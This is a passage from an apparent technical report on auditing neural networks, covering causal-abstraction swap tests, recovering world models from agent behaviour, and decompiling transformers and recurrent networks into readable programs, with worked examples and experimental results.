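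Auditors use such models to ask what would have happened under different conditions. Suppose the system warns about a closing aircraft 2.5 km away. An investigator can keep the distance the same, set `near` to false and recalculate. If the warning stops, the fault is in the line that calculates `near`, and if it continues, the fault is in the last line. Justifying a decision also relies on claims about interventions, such as "the warning would not have sounded at 2.5 km".

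### Swapping an intermediate sum

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, and an auditor wants to know whether it does so in this order:

```
s      = a + b
output = s + c
```

The auditor runs the causal model on 1, 2 and 3, which gives an *s* of 3 and an output of 6. A second input of 4, 5 and 9 gives an *s* of 9 and an output of 18. If the auditor reruns the first input but uses the *s* from the second, the model's output is 9 + 3 = 12.

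The auditor then does the same with the network, copying the internal values that supposedly hold *s* from the second run into the first. The causal model predicts an output of 12. If those values actually hold *b* + *c*, the output is 1 + 14 = 15, and if they don't affect the output, it stays at 6.

One successful swap proves little, because with 4, 5 and 6 as the second input, a network that stores *a* + *b* and one that stores *b* + *c* would both give 12. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) therefore considers every ordered pair of inputs. If the network and the causal model give the same output after every swap, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network, and the network implements it. The share of swaps on which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short. *Causal Abstraction*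 (2023) develops the theory further and presents it as a safeguard against "just-so" stories about networks, the same danger that Kroll saw in explanations of individual behaviours.

Swaps can reveal faults that ordinary tests miss. Geiger and colleagues give an example that fits the last line of the aircraft rule, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

```
h₁ = 0.45 × near + 0.05 × closing
h₂ = 0.05 × near + 0.50 × closing
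warn if h₁ + h₂ > 1
```

This network is right on all four possible inputs. When both facts are true, the total is 1.05, and otherwise it is at most 0.55. Suppose an auditor takes h₁ to represent `near`. The auditor runs the network on an aircraft that is near and closing, but replaces h₁ with its value for an aircraft that is near and moving away. Both aircraft are near, so the rule predicts no change. But h₁ falls from 0.50 to 0.45, the total falls to exactly 1, and the warning stops. This happens because h₁ also carries a little information about `closing`.

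There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, which makes 32 tests. The network fails six of them, for a swap accuracy of 81.25%.

### Training a network to pass

Geiger and colleagues use failed swaps to train the network. They first choose which internal values should stand for each variable. For each pair of inputs, the software performs the swap in the causal model to get the correct output, performs the matching swap in the network, and adjusts the weights to bring the network's output closer:

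```
loss = sum of ℓ(causal model's output after the swap,
                network's output after the same swap)
```

After one training step on a failed swap, the "and" network passed all 32 tests. Its h₁ still depended slightly on `closing`, but no longer enough to change any answer.

If this loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the causal model is guaranteed to be an abstraction of the network. That guarantee rarely applies in practice, because the loss seldom reaches zero and researchers sample the pairs instead of covering them all. A program with a million possible inputs has a trillion ordered pairs. The guarantee covers swaps of one variable at a time.

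The researchers tested the method on a puzzle made of four handwritten digits in a square. The digit at the top left determines which of the other three is the answer. The training examples left out some combinations of digit and position that the test examples included. Every version of the network got more than 99% of the training puzzles right.

| Training method | Right answers on new puzzles | Swap accuracy on new puzzles |
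|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Extra puzzles made by exchanging digits between images | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Internal swaps within the same position | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Internal swaps within and between positions | 93.9% | 94.9% |

The network trained on swaps within the same position had a swap accuracy of 99.5% on familiar puzzles. An auditor who tested only those puzzles would have concluded that it implemented the causal model, even though it failed on almost every new puzzle. Swaps between positions probably helped because they trained the network on digits in positions where it had never seen them.

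In a language task, the network had to decide whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it. Extra training examples produced perfect answers but very low swap accuracy, while swap training brought both answer accuracy and swap accuracy close to 100%. Correct answers were therefore no evidence that the network used the intended mechanism. Swap training worked much less well for teaching a simulated agent to follow commands on a grid. The best swap accuracy was 8.5% when the commands required longer routes than those in training.

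Results also depend on which part of the network researchers assign to each variable. In the digit puzzle, aligning the variables with layers near the output was ineffective. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method to predict blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, notes that results can vary with the mapping.

When the training succeeds, an auditor who knows the mapping can test a variable inside the network almost as directly as they could test the `near` line in the source program. The auditor can also use swaps to support a justification, at least for inputs like those tested. Changing a mechanism still requires retraining the network.

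### Parts of the network that nobody assigned

Ordinary swap training never tests the parts of the network that have no assigned variable, so those parts can affect the output in ways the causal model does not describe. In the addition network, one such part might add *c* to the total while another subtracts it. The two would cancel in every ordinary run and every swap of *s*, but disturbing either one would change the answer.

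In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) discouraged this with stricter training, which also swaps the unassigned parts and penalises the network if its output changes. They used this method to build 86 small transformers with known mechanisms, 85 of them based on programs compiled with Tracr. They trained the 16 main ones until every swap in a validation set gave the right result, for both assigned and unassigned parts. In networks trained the ordinary way, some unassigned parts still had a large effect on the output.

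Like the Tracr networks described earlier, the InterpBench networks serve as test cases for tools that search for mechanisms, but their weights look much more like those of ordinary trained networks. An earlier comparison found two such tools about equally good, but one was clearly better on InterpBench.

Even the stricter training constrains the unassigned parts only on the kinds of input it uses. Those parts may also add a constant amount to the output, which swapping cannot reveal. When Gupta and colleagues replaced internal values with zeros instead of swapping them, some unassigned parts affected the answers. They say the network may therefore not work entirely by the intended mechanisms, although many researchers consider tests with zeros unreliable because they put a network in unnatural states.

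The method also often fails to produce a usable network. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add 30 more programs to the collection. In 21 cases, the trained transformer did not reproduce its source program's behaviour on new inputs. Another program took too long to compile, which left eight. Anyone who trains a causal model into a network should therefore compare the two on new inputs before relying on the causal model to describe the network.

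### When the map does the work

Geiger et al. and Gupta et al. decide before training where in the network each variable belongs. An auditor who receives a finished network has to search for the variables, which may each be spread across many internal values. Researchers therefore look for a transformation, called an alignment map, that turns a layer's values into a new list of the same length, in which different variables have separate entries. They swap entries in this list, then convert it back.

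Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that this search can succeed too easily. If the map may be as complicated as the researcher likes, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. Their proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs produce different internal values in every layer.
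- In every layer, some setting of the internal values leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough internal values, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers.

Because a layer's values are different for every input, a complicated enough map can compute the whole input from them. It can then run the algorithm itself and set internal values that make the network give the predicted output. The addition network would pass every test for (*a* + *b*) + *c* with one such map and every test for *a* + (*b* + *c*) with another, so an auditor would learn about the maps but almost nothing about the network.

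Unlike the theorem, the experiments also covered networks that could not do the task. In one experiment, the network had to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm had one variable, the order in which the names appeared. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, using a small reversible neural network as the map. The map achieved perfect swap accuracy even on models with random weights. In a simpler true-or-false task, where guessing would score about 50%, the most complicated map scored over 80% on an untrained network.

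One response is to allow only simple maps. When Sutter and colleagues restricted the map to linear transformations, which can rotate a layer's values but not bend them, it no longer matched the untrained 410-million-weight model well. Its swap accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as it should in a useful test, but the researchers could not give a formal reason to trust the linear test. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may have learned part of the task too. Other research has found that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear search could miss.

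Auditors can also test the map on unfamiliar inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem does not imply that anyone could learn it from limited data. The maps in their main experiments worked on sentences outside the training set, but the learned map failed when the test sentences contained only new names.

Another useful control is an untrained copy of the network, which Jenner and colleagues used for their chess probe. Fixing a simple map before training, as InterpBench does, gives stronger protection because nobody can adjust the map afterwards to improve the result. These precautions make a successful match more informative but not conclusive. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats such a match as necessary but not sufficient, since several algorithms may fit the same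 network.

### Recovering a world model from behaviour

Swap tests require access to the network's internal values and a proposed causal model to compare them with. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an auditor can recover an agent's world model without either. The agent must pursue whatever goal it is given and be capable enough, and the auditor then needs only its choices. A world model here is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another.

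The auditor has the agent choose between two bets. Suppose a robot presses a button that opens a door with unknown probability. The auditor gives it the goal of either turning left first and then having the door open at most *k* times in 100 presses, or turning right first and then having it open more than *k* times. The robot's first turn shows which outcome it treats as more likely. If a perfect robot turns right when *k* is 69 and left when *k* is 70, the button opens the door with a probability of about 0.7.

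The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent observes them fully and can get from any one to any other, and that the probabilities never change. There must be at least two actions, and the agent must not choose between them at random. It must also be competent at every goal with up to *n* sub-goals, meaning that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If *P* is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate is then at most:

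```
√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives a version of the proof in which 100 presses make a goal with 201 sub-goals. With *P* at 0.7 and δ at 0.1, the bound is about 0.05. To reduce it to 0.005, the agent would have to be equally reliable on goals with about 20,000 sub-goals. For an event with a true probability of 0.001, the bound at 201 sub-goals is about 0.003, three times the probability, so an auditor worried about a rare disaster might learn very little.

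Richens and colleagues also proved that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is competent only at goals it must achieve with its next step. For agents that plan further ahead, the method can be more accurate than the theorem guarantees. The researchers tested it on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the error, but the average error still fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

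Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that cannot fully observe their surroundings. In the second extension, goals refer to the true state of the environment, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has.

The competence condition is a serious obstacle to using the theorem in an audit. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a non-optimal agent decides only from its current state and goal, without random choices, no bound below 100% on its failure rate holds for goals of every length. The paper proposes certifying one transition at a time instead, which reduced the error bound in its experiment from 5.31% to 0.67% for goals with 100 sub-goals. But to certify a transition, the auditor needs its true probability or a very good estimate. The original theorem has a similar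 problem, since checking that an agent comes close to the best possible chance of success usually requires knowing that chance. Lu and colleagues also showed that when an agent performs badly, its behaviour can fit a false model of the world in which it would be performing well.

The number of goals is another obstacle. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) calculates that recovering all 2,000 possible transitions in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions would require competence at about 200,000 goals with 100 sub-goals each. An agent that browses the web doesn't even have a manageable list of states.

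Even a perfectly recovered model would leave out some of what a causal model contains. Suppose a lamp and an alarm always come on in the same step. The recovered model would show that they occur together, but not whether the lamp triggers the alarm, so it could not predict whether the alarm would still come on if the lamp were removed. Richens and colleagues also note that their theorem shows the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, but does not show that the agent uses one to plan, so an auditor could learn how the door responds to the button without learning how the robot decides to press it.

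Auditors with access to an agent's internal estimates can learn more about its world model from fewer goals. Letcher and colleagues studied agents that estimate the future reward of each action, and searched for the world model that best fits those estimates. They trained a simulated two-jointed arm to move its fingertip to any of four positions. The arm's reward estimates were rough, but the recovered model was highly accurate. Using only that model, they trained a controller that made the joints reach target speeds almost as well as possible. The arm's own training had rewarded only positions, so the recovered model exposed an ability that tests of its trained goals would have missed. The method requires a fully observed environment and an agent that estimates future reward, and they have not tested it on very large environments with finitely many states. They leave auditing tools based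 on the method to future work.

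## Can a program be recovered from a network?

To restore what compiling removed, an auditor needs the network's decision procedure, written as rules or code, and not just a world model. Researchers call the attempt to recover this procedure "program extraction" or "decompilation". It is easiest when the network still has some of the structure of a program.

### Putting rules in and taking them out

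In the early 1990s, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik developed KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural network). They turned experts' rules into a network, trained it on examples, and then extracted revised rules from it.

KBANN gives each condition in a rule a weight of 4 and sets a threshold that the total passes only when every condition holds. For "near and closing", the threshold is 6. Two true conditions total 8, and one gives only 4.

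Training then shifts the weights. To recover rules, Towell and Shavlik grouped similar weights, replaced each weight with its group's average, removed groups that made no difference and readjusted the thresholds. Suppose a unit has four conditions with weights of 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 0.1, and a threshold of 6. The fourth condition hardly matters, and any two of the first three are enough to pass the threshold, so the new rule is "at least two of the first three conditions".

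They tested the method on finding functional sites in DNA. The extracted rules were about as accurate as the trained networks, and more accurate than rules that other programs revised without a network. The method assumes that training adjusts the weights without changing what each unit stands for. That is plausible when every unit started out as a named rule, which is not the case in an ordinary network.

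### Automata and decision trees

A recurrent neural network reads its input one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but it carries forward only which one of a fixed set of named states it is in. For example, an automaton that checks whether a string has an odd number of 1s needs two states, "odd" and "even", and switches between them at every 1.

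In 2018, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who later introduced RASP, extracted automata from trained recurrent networks by querying them. A standard learning algorithm builds a candidate automaton from the network's classifications of particular strings. The software then compares the candidate with a simplified map of the network's hidden states. If the two classify a string differently, the software runs the network on that string to determine whether to correct the automaton or refine the map. The method produced accurate automata. It also found strings that some networks misclassified despite perfect test scores, and an auditor could use those strings even without the automaton.

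VIPER, published in the same year by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, extracts decision trees from policy networks. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a situation and ends in an action. As the tree plays the game, VIPER records the action the network would have taken in each situation the tree reaches. It then retrains the tree, giving most weight to situations where a wrong action would badly hurt performance. The researchers proved that one of their trees never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong.

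That proof covers only the tree, not the network. VIPER works in the opposite direction, training the tree, a readable program, to imitate a network, so the two can disagree on any input nobody tested. Engineers can avoid this problem by using the tree instead of the network, if the tree plays well enough.

### A decompiler for compiled networks

A Tracr network should be easy to decompile, because a known program determines all its weights. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a second neural network to recover the program. This decompiler needed many examples of networks paired with descriptions of how they work. *Decompiling Tracr Transformers*, a blog post about the project, explains that it is much easier to start with the description and make the network from it. The researchers generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines,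 compiled them with Tracr, and trained the decompiler to read the weight matrices and write the code.

On 1,000 new programs, it reproduced the original code exactly in 26% of cases and wrote a program with the same behaviour in 73%. One of these programs replaced negative values with zero where the original took the absolute value, which made no difference because the variable was never negative.

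The decompiler's code ran without errors in 91% of cases. About 18% of its outputs were therefore programs that ran but did not compute what the network computed. An auditor could not identify these programs from the code alone, but could find many of them by running each program and its network on the same inputs.

Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge that their method is far from practical use. The decompiler has about a thousand times as many weights as the networks it decompiles. Trained networks have dense weights with no obvious pattern, unlike Tracr's, which are mostly zeros. Even when the decompiler succeeds, a person may need several minutes to work out what the resulting program of 5 to 12 lines does.

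### From a recurrent network to Python

*Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPS, a method for extracting Python programs from trained recurrent networks without human inspection.

MIPS first searches for a very small network that gets every test answer right. It then rewrites the network in a simpler form with the same outputs, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

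The next step is to find discrete values in the hidden states. When the researchers recorded 10,000 hidden states from a network that adds binary numbers, the states formed four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, here the digit to write and the digit to carry. Other networks store whole numbers as evenly spaced points. For example, the gaps between 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS would read them as 1, 2, 4 and 5.

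Once the states are discrete, a lookup table can describe the whole network by listing the next state and output for each combination of state and input. MIPS then looks for a short formula that reproduces the table. For binary addition, this search could recover the rule for carrying a digit.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, solved 30 by writing programs, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 failed. Language models have improved greatly since then, but writing a program for a task is different from recovering the program a network uses. A newly written program might solve the task by another method, in which case it would not help explain the network's mistakes.

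The computation MIPS needs grows rapidly with the number of bits, because it tries every way of matching clusters to bit patterns. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. MIPS also starts from networks chosen for being small and accurate, but auditors usually have to take the network they are given.

### Networks designed to be read

Transformers are harder to decompile than these recurrent networks, partly because they often store several features in overlapping sets of numbers. One solution is to change the design before training. Transformer Programs, a 2023 approach, restricts a transformer so that software can convert the trained network directly into a readable program. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports that those programs typically handle only variables with a fixed set of possible values. The paper's design, the Discrete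 Transformer, also handles continuous quantities such as heights and speeds.

The Discrete Transformer stores every result as a separate variable, instead of adding each layer's results to the same list of numbers as an ordinary transformer does. Its attention heads can only copy a value from one position to another. Tiny networks do the calculations, usually by reading two variables and outputting one number. Early in training, each component reads a blend of variables. The training software gradually reduces the blending until each input comes from a single variable.

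To extract the program, the software checks whether each attention head follows a recognisable pattern, such as always copying from the previous position. It then searches for a formula that matches the inputs and outputs of each tiny network. One task was to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1. With duplicate variables merged, the extracted code amounts to:

```
v      = (previous − 0.41) × (current − 0.41) × 3.57 − 0.61
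output = −0.56 × v + 0.17 × current + 0.17 × previous
```

These lines are completely explicit, but few readers would recognise the rule. Multiplying them out gives, apart from rounding:

```
output = current + previous − 2 × current × previous
```

If both bits are 1, the result is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and if only one of them is 1, the result is 1.

The extracted programs scored 100%, to the nearest per cent, on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. Their worst score was 2%, on a physics task called "magnetic". MIPS scored 100% on 21 of the 24. The extracted programs also had small errors on five tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot handle. The researchers had left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, such as recognising palindromes.

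Zhang and colleagues could influence which program a network learned by restricting its components. A network trained to find the larger of two numbers normally used arithmetic. When they removed the components that do arithmetic, it learned to find the larger number with attention and copy it. Developers could use similar restrictions to get programs that are easier for auditors to check.

The design that makes these models readable also makes them less flexible. Each attention head copies only one value at a time, so a task that combines information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer. The experiments used small models. Developers have to choose the design before training, so it doesn't help an auditor who receives an ordinary transformer.

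### Rewriting an ordinary transformer

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract programs from transformers that have a standard design and were trained in the standard way. They trained small models of the same type as GPT-2, each on a single task. Their method rewrites a network in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP that computes attention with softmax, as real transformers do, and then simplifies the result.

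The main obstacle to an exact rewriting is layer normalisation, a step that keeps a transformer's internal values on a similar scale. For a vector *x*, with learned numbers γ and β, it calculates:

```
(x − mean of x) ÷ (standard deviation of x) × γ + β
```

The standard deviation depends on every number in the vector. If one part of the vector changes, the division rescales all the others, so nobody can describe the effect of one part separately. The researchers therefore assume that a constant γ′ can take the place of the division without noticeably changing the network's outputs:

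```
(x − mean of x) × γ′ + β
```

The paper proves that any GPT-2-style transformer that meets this assumption has a D-RASP program with exactly the same outputs, and that the program can be calculated from the weights.

The calculation works by separating sums into their parts. At each position, the transformer starts with the sum of two vectors, one for the token and one for its position in the text. An attention head scores a pair of positions by multiplying their vectors together. Multiplying out (token + position) × (token + position) gives four terms, and each term becomes a line of the program. For a transformer with one layer and one attention head, the result is:

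```
s1 = select(q=token, k=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=pos)
s3 = select(q=pos, k=token)
s4 = select(q=pos, k=pos)
a1 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=token)
a2 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=pos)
m  = elementwise_op(token+pos+a1+a2)
logits1 = project(token)
logits2 = project(pos)
logits3 = project(a1)
logits4 = project(a2)
logits5 = project(m)
prediction = softmax(logits1+logits2+logits3+logits4+logits5)
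```

The `select` and `aggregate` lines describe attention, as in Tracr's letter-counting program, but here `select` gives each pair of positions a score instead of a yes or no. The `elementwise_op` line describes the position-by-position layer. The `project` lines turn each variable into scores for the possible next tokens, and the last line converts the total scores into probabilities.

The `select` and `project` lines also come with tables of numbers calculated from the weights. In the extracted programs, the rows and columns of these tables stand for things like tokens and positions. An auditor can look up, for instance, how strongly the letter "b" attends to the letter "a", which nobody could read directly from the original weights.

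The difficulty is that the program gets much longer with each added layer. The first layer of this example starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, and ends with five, so an attention head in a second layer would have 25 pairs of variables to compare instead of four. If each layer has four heads, and the position-by-position layers are split to handle one variable at a time, the number of variables grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20,000 over four layers. The program for a network of this kind has 56 lines with one layer and 16,201,616 with four. By the same formula, the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, would need more than 10<sup>32</sup> lines.

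Like the first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the full program is exact but far too long for anyone to read.

### Cutting the program down

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues remove connections and see whether the network's outputs change. They put a gate on each connection inside the network. Closing the gate replaces the signal with a learned constant, which carries no information about the input. They train the gates to reduce:

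```
loss = difference between the original and pruned networks' outputs
     + λ × expected number of open connections
```

The first part penalises the software for closing gates that matter, and the second penalises it for leaving gates open. A larger λ gives a shorter program that tends to match the network less well.

To avoid writing out all 16 million lines, the researchers first prune connections between whole components, each of which may correspond to thousands of lines. They then expand only the surviving connections and prune again in more detail.

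They try many values of λ and keep the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90% on random inputs of up to 150 tokens. For tasks with a written answer, an input counts as a match only if the program and the network agree at every position of the answer.

The final step replaces the remaining tables with simple patterns, called primitives, from a library. For example, `k==q` selects matching tokens, and `k==q-1` selects the previous position. Other primitives replace position-by-position operations. One of these turns the largest number in a list into 1 and the rest into 0. If no primitive works, the software tries to simplify the table by setting most of its entries to zero and rounding the others to whole numbers.

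People still have to do much of the interpretation. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of the `select` tables, 30% of the `project` tables and 19% of the position-by-position operations. A reader has to study heat maps or example inputs and outputs to understand the rest.

### Finding the most frequent letter

The clearest example is a network that names the most frequent letter in a text. Pruning reduced the four-layer network's program from 16,201,616 lines to three:

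```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1    = project(inp=a1, op=(q==k),
                     special_op=(uniform selection))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Suppose the text is "obro", with one marker before it and another after it. The first line has no selector (`s=[]`), so it gives all six positions equal weight. `a1` therefore holds each token's share of the text, which is 2/6 for "o" and 1/6 for "b", "r" and each marker. The most frequent token has the largest value in `a1`, as Bakalova (2026) explains in a plain-language article with the same title as the paper.

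The second line turns each letter's share into that letter's score. The primitive multiplies the share by 10,000, so "o" scores about 3,333, while "b" and "r" score about 1,667. The `special_op` setting gives the markers no score based on their shares. Without it, a one-letter text would produce a three-way tie between the letter and the two markers. The third line converts the scores into probabilities, and "o" gets almost all of the probability because its score is so much higher than the others.

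An auditor can see from these lines that the order of the letters does not affect the program's answer and that two equally common letters would get equal scores. The auditor could then test what the network does with a tie.

There is good evidence that this program is not specific to one network. The one-layer network, whose full program has 56 lines, gave an equivalent program. Huang and colleagues also trained ten one-layer networks from different random starting weights. After pruning, the networks had seven different sets of connections, but all ten gave the same program. The programs for the original one-layer and four-layer networks matched those networks on about 99% and 100% of test inputs, respectively.

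Other recovered programs are also easy to follow. To copy the numbers 14, 23, 6 and 9, one network first records at each position the number that came before. After it writes 23, it finds the position that follows 23 and writes the number there, 6. Researchers had already found this mechanism, known as an induction head, in language models.

Another network checks text made of opening and closing brackets, nested at most four deep. It allows a closing bracket if there have been more opening than closing brackets, the end of the text if there have been equally many, and another opening bracket if fewer than four are still open. The network calculates each symbol's share of the text instead of its count, but the start marker occurs exactly once, so its share corresponds to a count of one.

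Some programs are harder to read or match their networks less accurately. One copying program has a variable with a separate place for every possible combination of three symbols. A program that finds the most common bit in each of three bit strings, mixed together in one input, matched its network on 92% of inputs after pruning but on only 80% after primitives replaced some of its tables. A counting program fell from 94% to 86%. The replacement step did not reduce match accuracy on average, but because it did for these two programs, auditors should check the figure for the particular program they intend to use.

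### Which networks yield a program

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Earlier research had suggested that transformers learn to handle longer inputs on tasks that have short RASP programs. The team therefore expected to be able to decompile only the networks that generalised to the longer inputs.

Decompilation mostly worked for networks that generalised to longer inputs and failed for those that did not. Eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks had a network that generalised, and the researchers decompiled a network for each of the eight. They could not decompile the networks for the other three tasks, which were copying text with repeated symbols, adding binary numbers, and determining whether the number of 1s is even. They also tested networks on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules,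 such as correctly nested brackets. Fourteen of these networks generalised, and the researchers decompiled nine of them. They could not decompile any of the three that did not generalise.

For each task, these counts use the network that generalised best out of many with different designs and training settings, so an auditor with an arbitrary network should expect less success. Two of the three failures on algorithmic tasks are unsurprising because the networks had not fully learned their tasks. On inputs of the length used in training, the addition network got only 50% of answers right, and the network that checks for an even number of 1s got 93.9%.

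Another experiment shows how much depends on chance. For each of the eight tasks, the researchers trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting point.

| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit in three mixed strings | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
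| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying with no repeated symbol | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Copying with no repeated pair of symbols | 10 | 7 | 4 |

Only one of the ten counting networks generalised, and only one could be decompiled. Generalising does not guarantee a readable program. On the last task, all ten networks generalised, but three could not be decompiled.

Even more strikingly, decompilation failed for five formal-language networks that scored 100% at every length tested. One of them checks brackets nested up to three deep. Decompilation succeeded for similar networks with limits of two, four and twelve, and the programs it recovered were much alike. The rule for three is no more complicated, but that network relied on the division in layer normalisation, which the method has to remove.

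### When there is no short program

An auditor has most reason to worry about a network that works in tests and might still fail in unfamiliar conditions, but this method is least likely to produce a program for such a network.

Huang and colleagues examined six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate at the lengths used in training but did badly on the longest inputs. To test whether decompilation was failing because it also had to reproduce the networks' erratic behaviour on longer inputs, they repeated it using only the lengths on which the networks did well.

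This worked for three of the six. For the other three, match accuracy fell almost to zero when the researchers removed the division from layer normalisation. A network can therefore give the right answer on nearly every test even though this method can't find a short program for it.

The programs for the three successes stop matching their networks on longer inputs, where the division begins to matter. An investigator could read them to understand how the networks normally operate, but not why the networks fail on longer inputs.

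Failed decompilation might still be a sign that a network will not generalise to longer inputs. After 1,400 training steps, one copying network was 99.9% accurate at training lengths but only 81.0% accurate on the longest inputs, and the researchers could not decompile it. By the end of training, it was 99.1% accurate on the longest inputs, and they could decompile it. Tests at training lengths would hardly have distinguished the two versions. The sign is unreliable, though. The researchers could not decompile the network for three levels of brackets, although it generalised, and they could decompile two networks for the mixed strings that did not generalise.

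Huang and colleagues regard the failures as a scientific finding about transformers, because some networks may not contain a short program. That is reasonable if the goal is to understand how transformers learn, but an auditor still has no program to read. It can also be hard to tell whether the network has no short program or the method missed one.

Developers have more options than auditors. If only one counting network in ten yields a program, a developer can train ten and use the one that does. This would be practical for small networks with a single task, but very expensive for a large model.

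### Language models

In slides presenting their work, Huang and colleagues say that a language model as a whole probably cannot be decompiled into a short RASP program. It learns grammar, facts about the world and many different tasks from extremely varied text, so there is little reason to expect a few lines of code to describe it. They think a language model might still contain short programs for particular tasks, but they leave testing this idea to future work. The best evidence for it is that induction heads in real language models work the same way as the recovered copying program.

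An auditor would first face several practical problems. The method is designed for GPT-2's way of representing positions, which newer language models have mostly replaced. It also needs a model that works without the division in layer normalisation. Other researchers have retrained language models to remove this division with little loss of performance, but the auditor would then be examining a modified version of the model.

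The tables would also become enormous. In the letter task, a table that relates every token to every other has about 30 rows and 30 columns. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so one such table would have about 2.5 billion entries. Nobody could read it unless it could be replaced by a simple pattern.

Even if researchers recovered a short program from part of a language model, an auditor would still need to know when that part determines the model's answer. In Leela's chess network, for example, the middle layers often computed a winning move that the network then did not play.

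## How can anyone tell that a recovered program is the right one?

A recovered program may be short and clear but still describe the network inaccurately. Researchers usually check this with match accuracy, the share of tested inputs on which the program and the network give the same output. Huang and colleagues chose their 90% threshold "based on common sense". Their recovered programs averaged 95%, and at that rate a program would differ from its network about 50,000 times in a million uses.

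### What a clean test shows

Suppose an auditor does much better and finds no mismatch in 3,000 independent samples. By the 3/*n* bound used earlier for missed warnings, the auditor can be 95% confident that the mismatch rate is below about 0.1%. If the rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding no mismatch would be only 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 5%. A rate just below 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 mismatches in a million uses.

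Even this limited assurance depends on the samples resembling the inputs in use. Suppose a network warns only when another aircraft is within 2 km and getting closer, but the recovered program warns whenever another aircraft is within 2 km. If every nearby aircraft in the sample was getting closer, the program matches the network on every sample. But it will also wrongly warn about nearby aircraft that are flying away, and more samples from the same source will not reveal this error.

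High match accuracy is also weak evidence about the mechanism when the network is nearly always right. If a network gets 99% of answers right, any correct program for the task will match it 99% of the time, even one written by someone who never looked at the network. The other 1% are the network's mistakes, which an auditor particularly wants to explain, so it makes sense to measure match accuracy separately on the inputs the network gets wrong.

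Auditors can also repeat the extraction with different settings and check whether the program changes. Huang and colleagues pruned each network several times, with different penalties for program length, and compared the runs that reached 90% match accuracy. For 10 of the 21 networks, every run gave the same program. For 17 of the 21, each run's set of connections either contained the published set or was part of it. The programs were therefore fairly stable, although a method can make the same mistake every time.

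### Simplified models that mislead

Extracting a program always involves simplifying the network. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplified network that agrees with the original on familiar inputs also agrees on new ones.

Researchers trained small transformers on text made of 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. It does this with attention, which compares a vector for the current position with one for each earlier position. The researchers simplified these vectors by keeping only the few directions in which the vectors varied most, a common way to study a network.

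With just four directions, the simplified network matched the original's predictions almost 100% of the time on patterns of opening and closing brackets that had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. An auditor who had studied the simplified network would have expected the original to fail on them. The simplified vectors seem to capture coarse facts, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and to lose finer details that the network needs for unfamiliar patterns.

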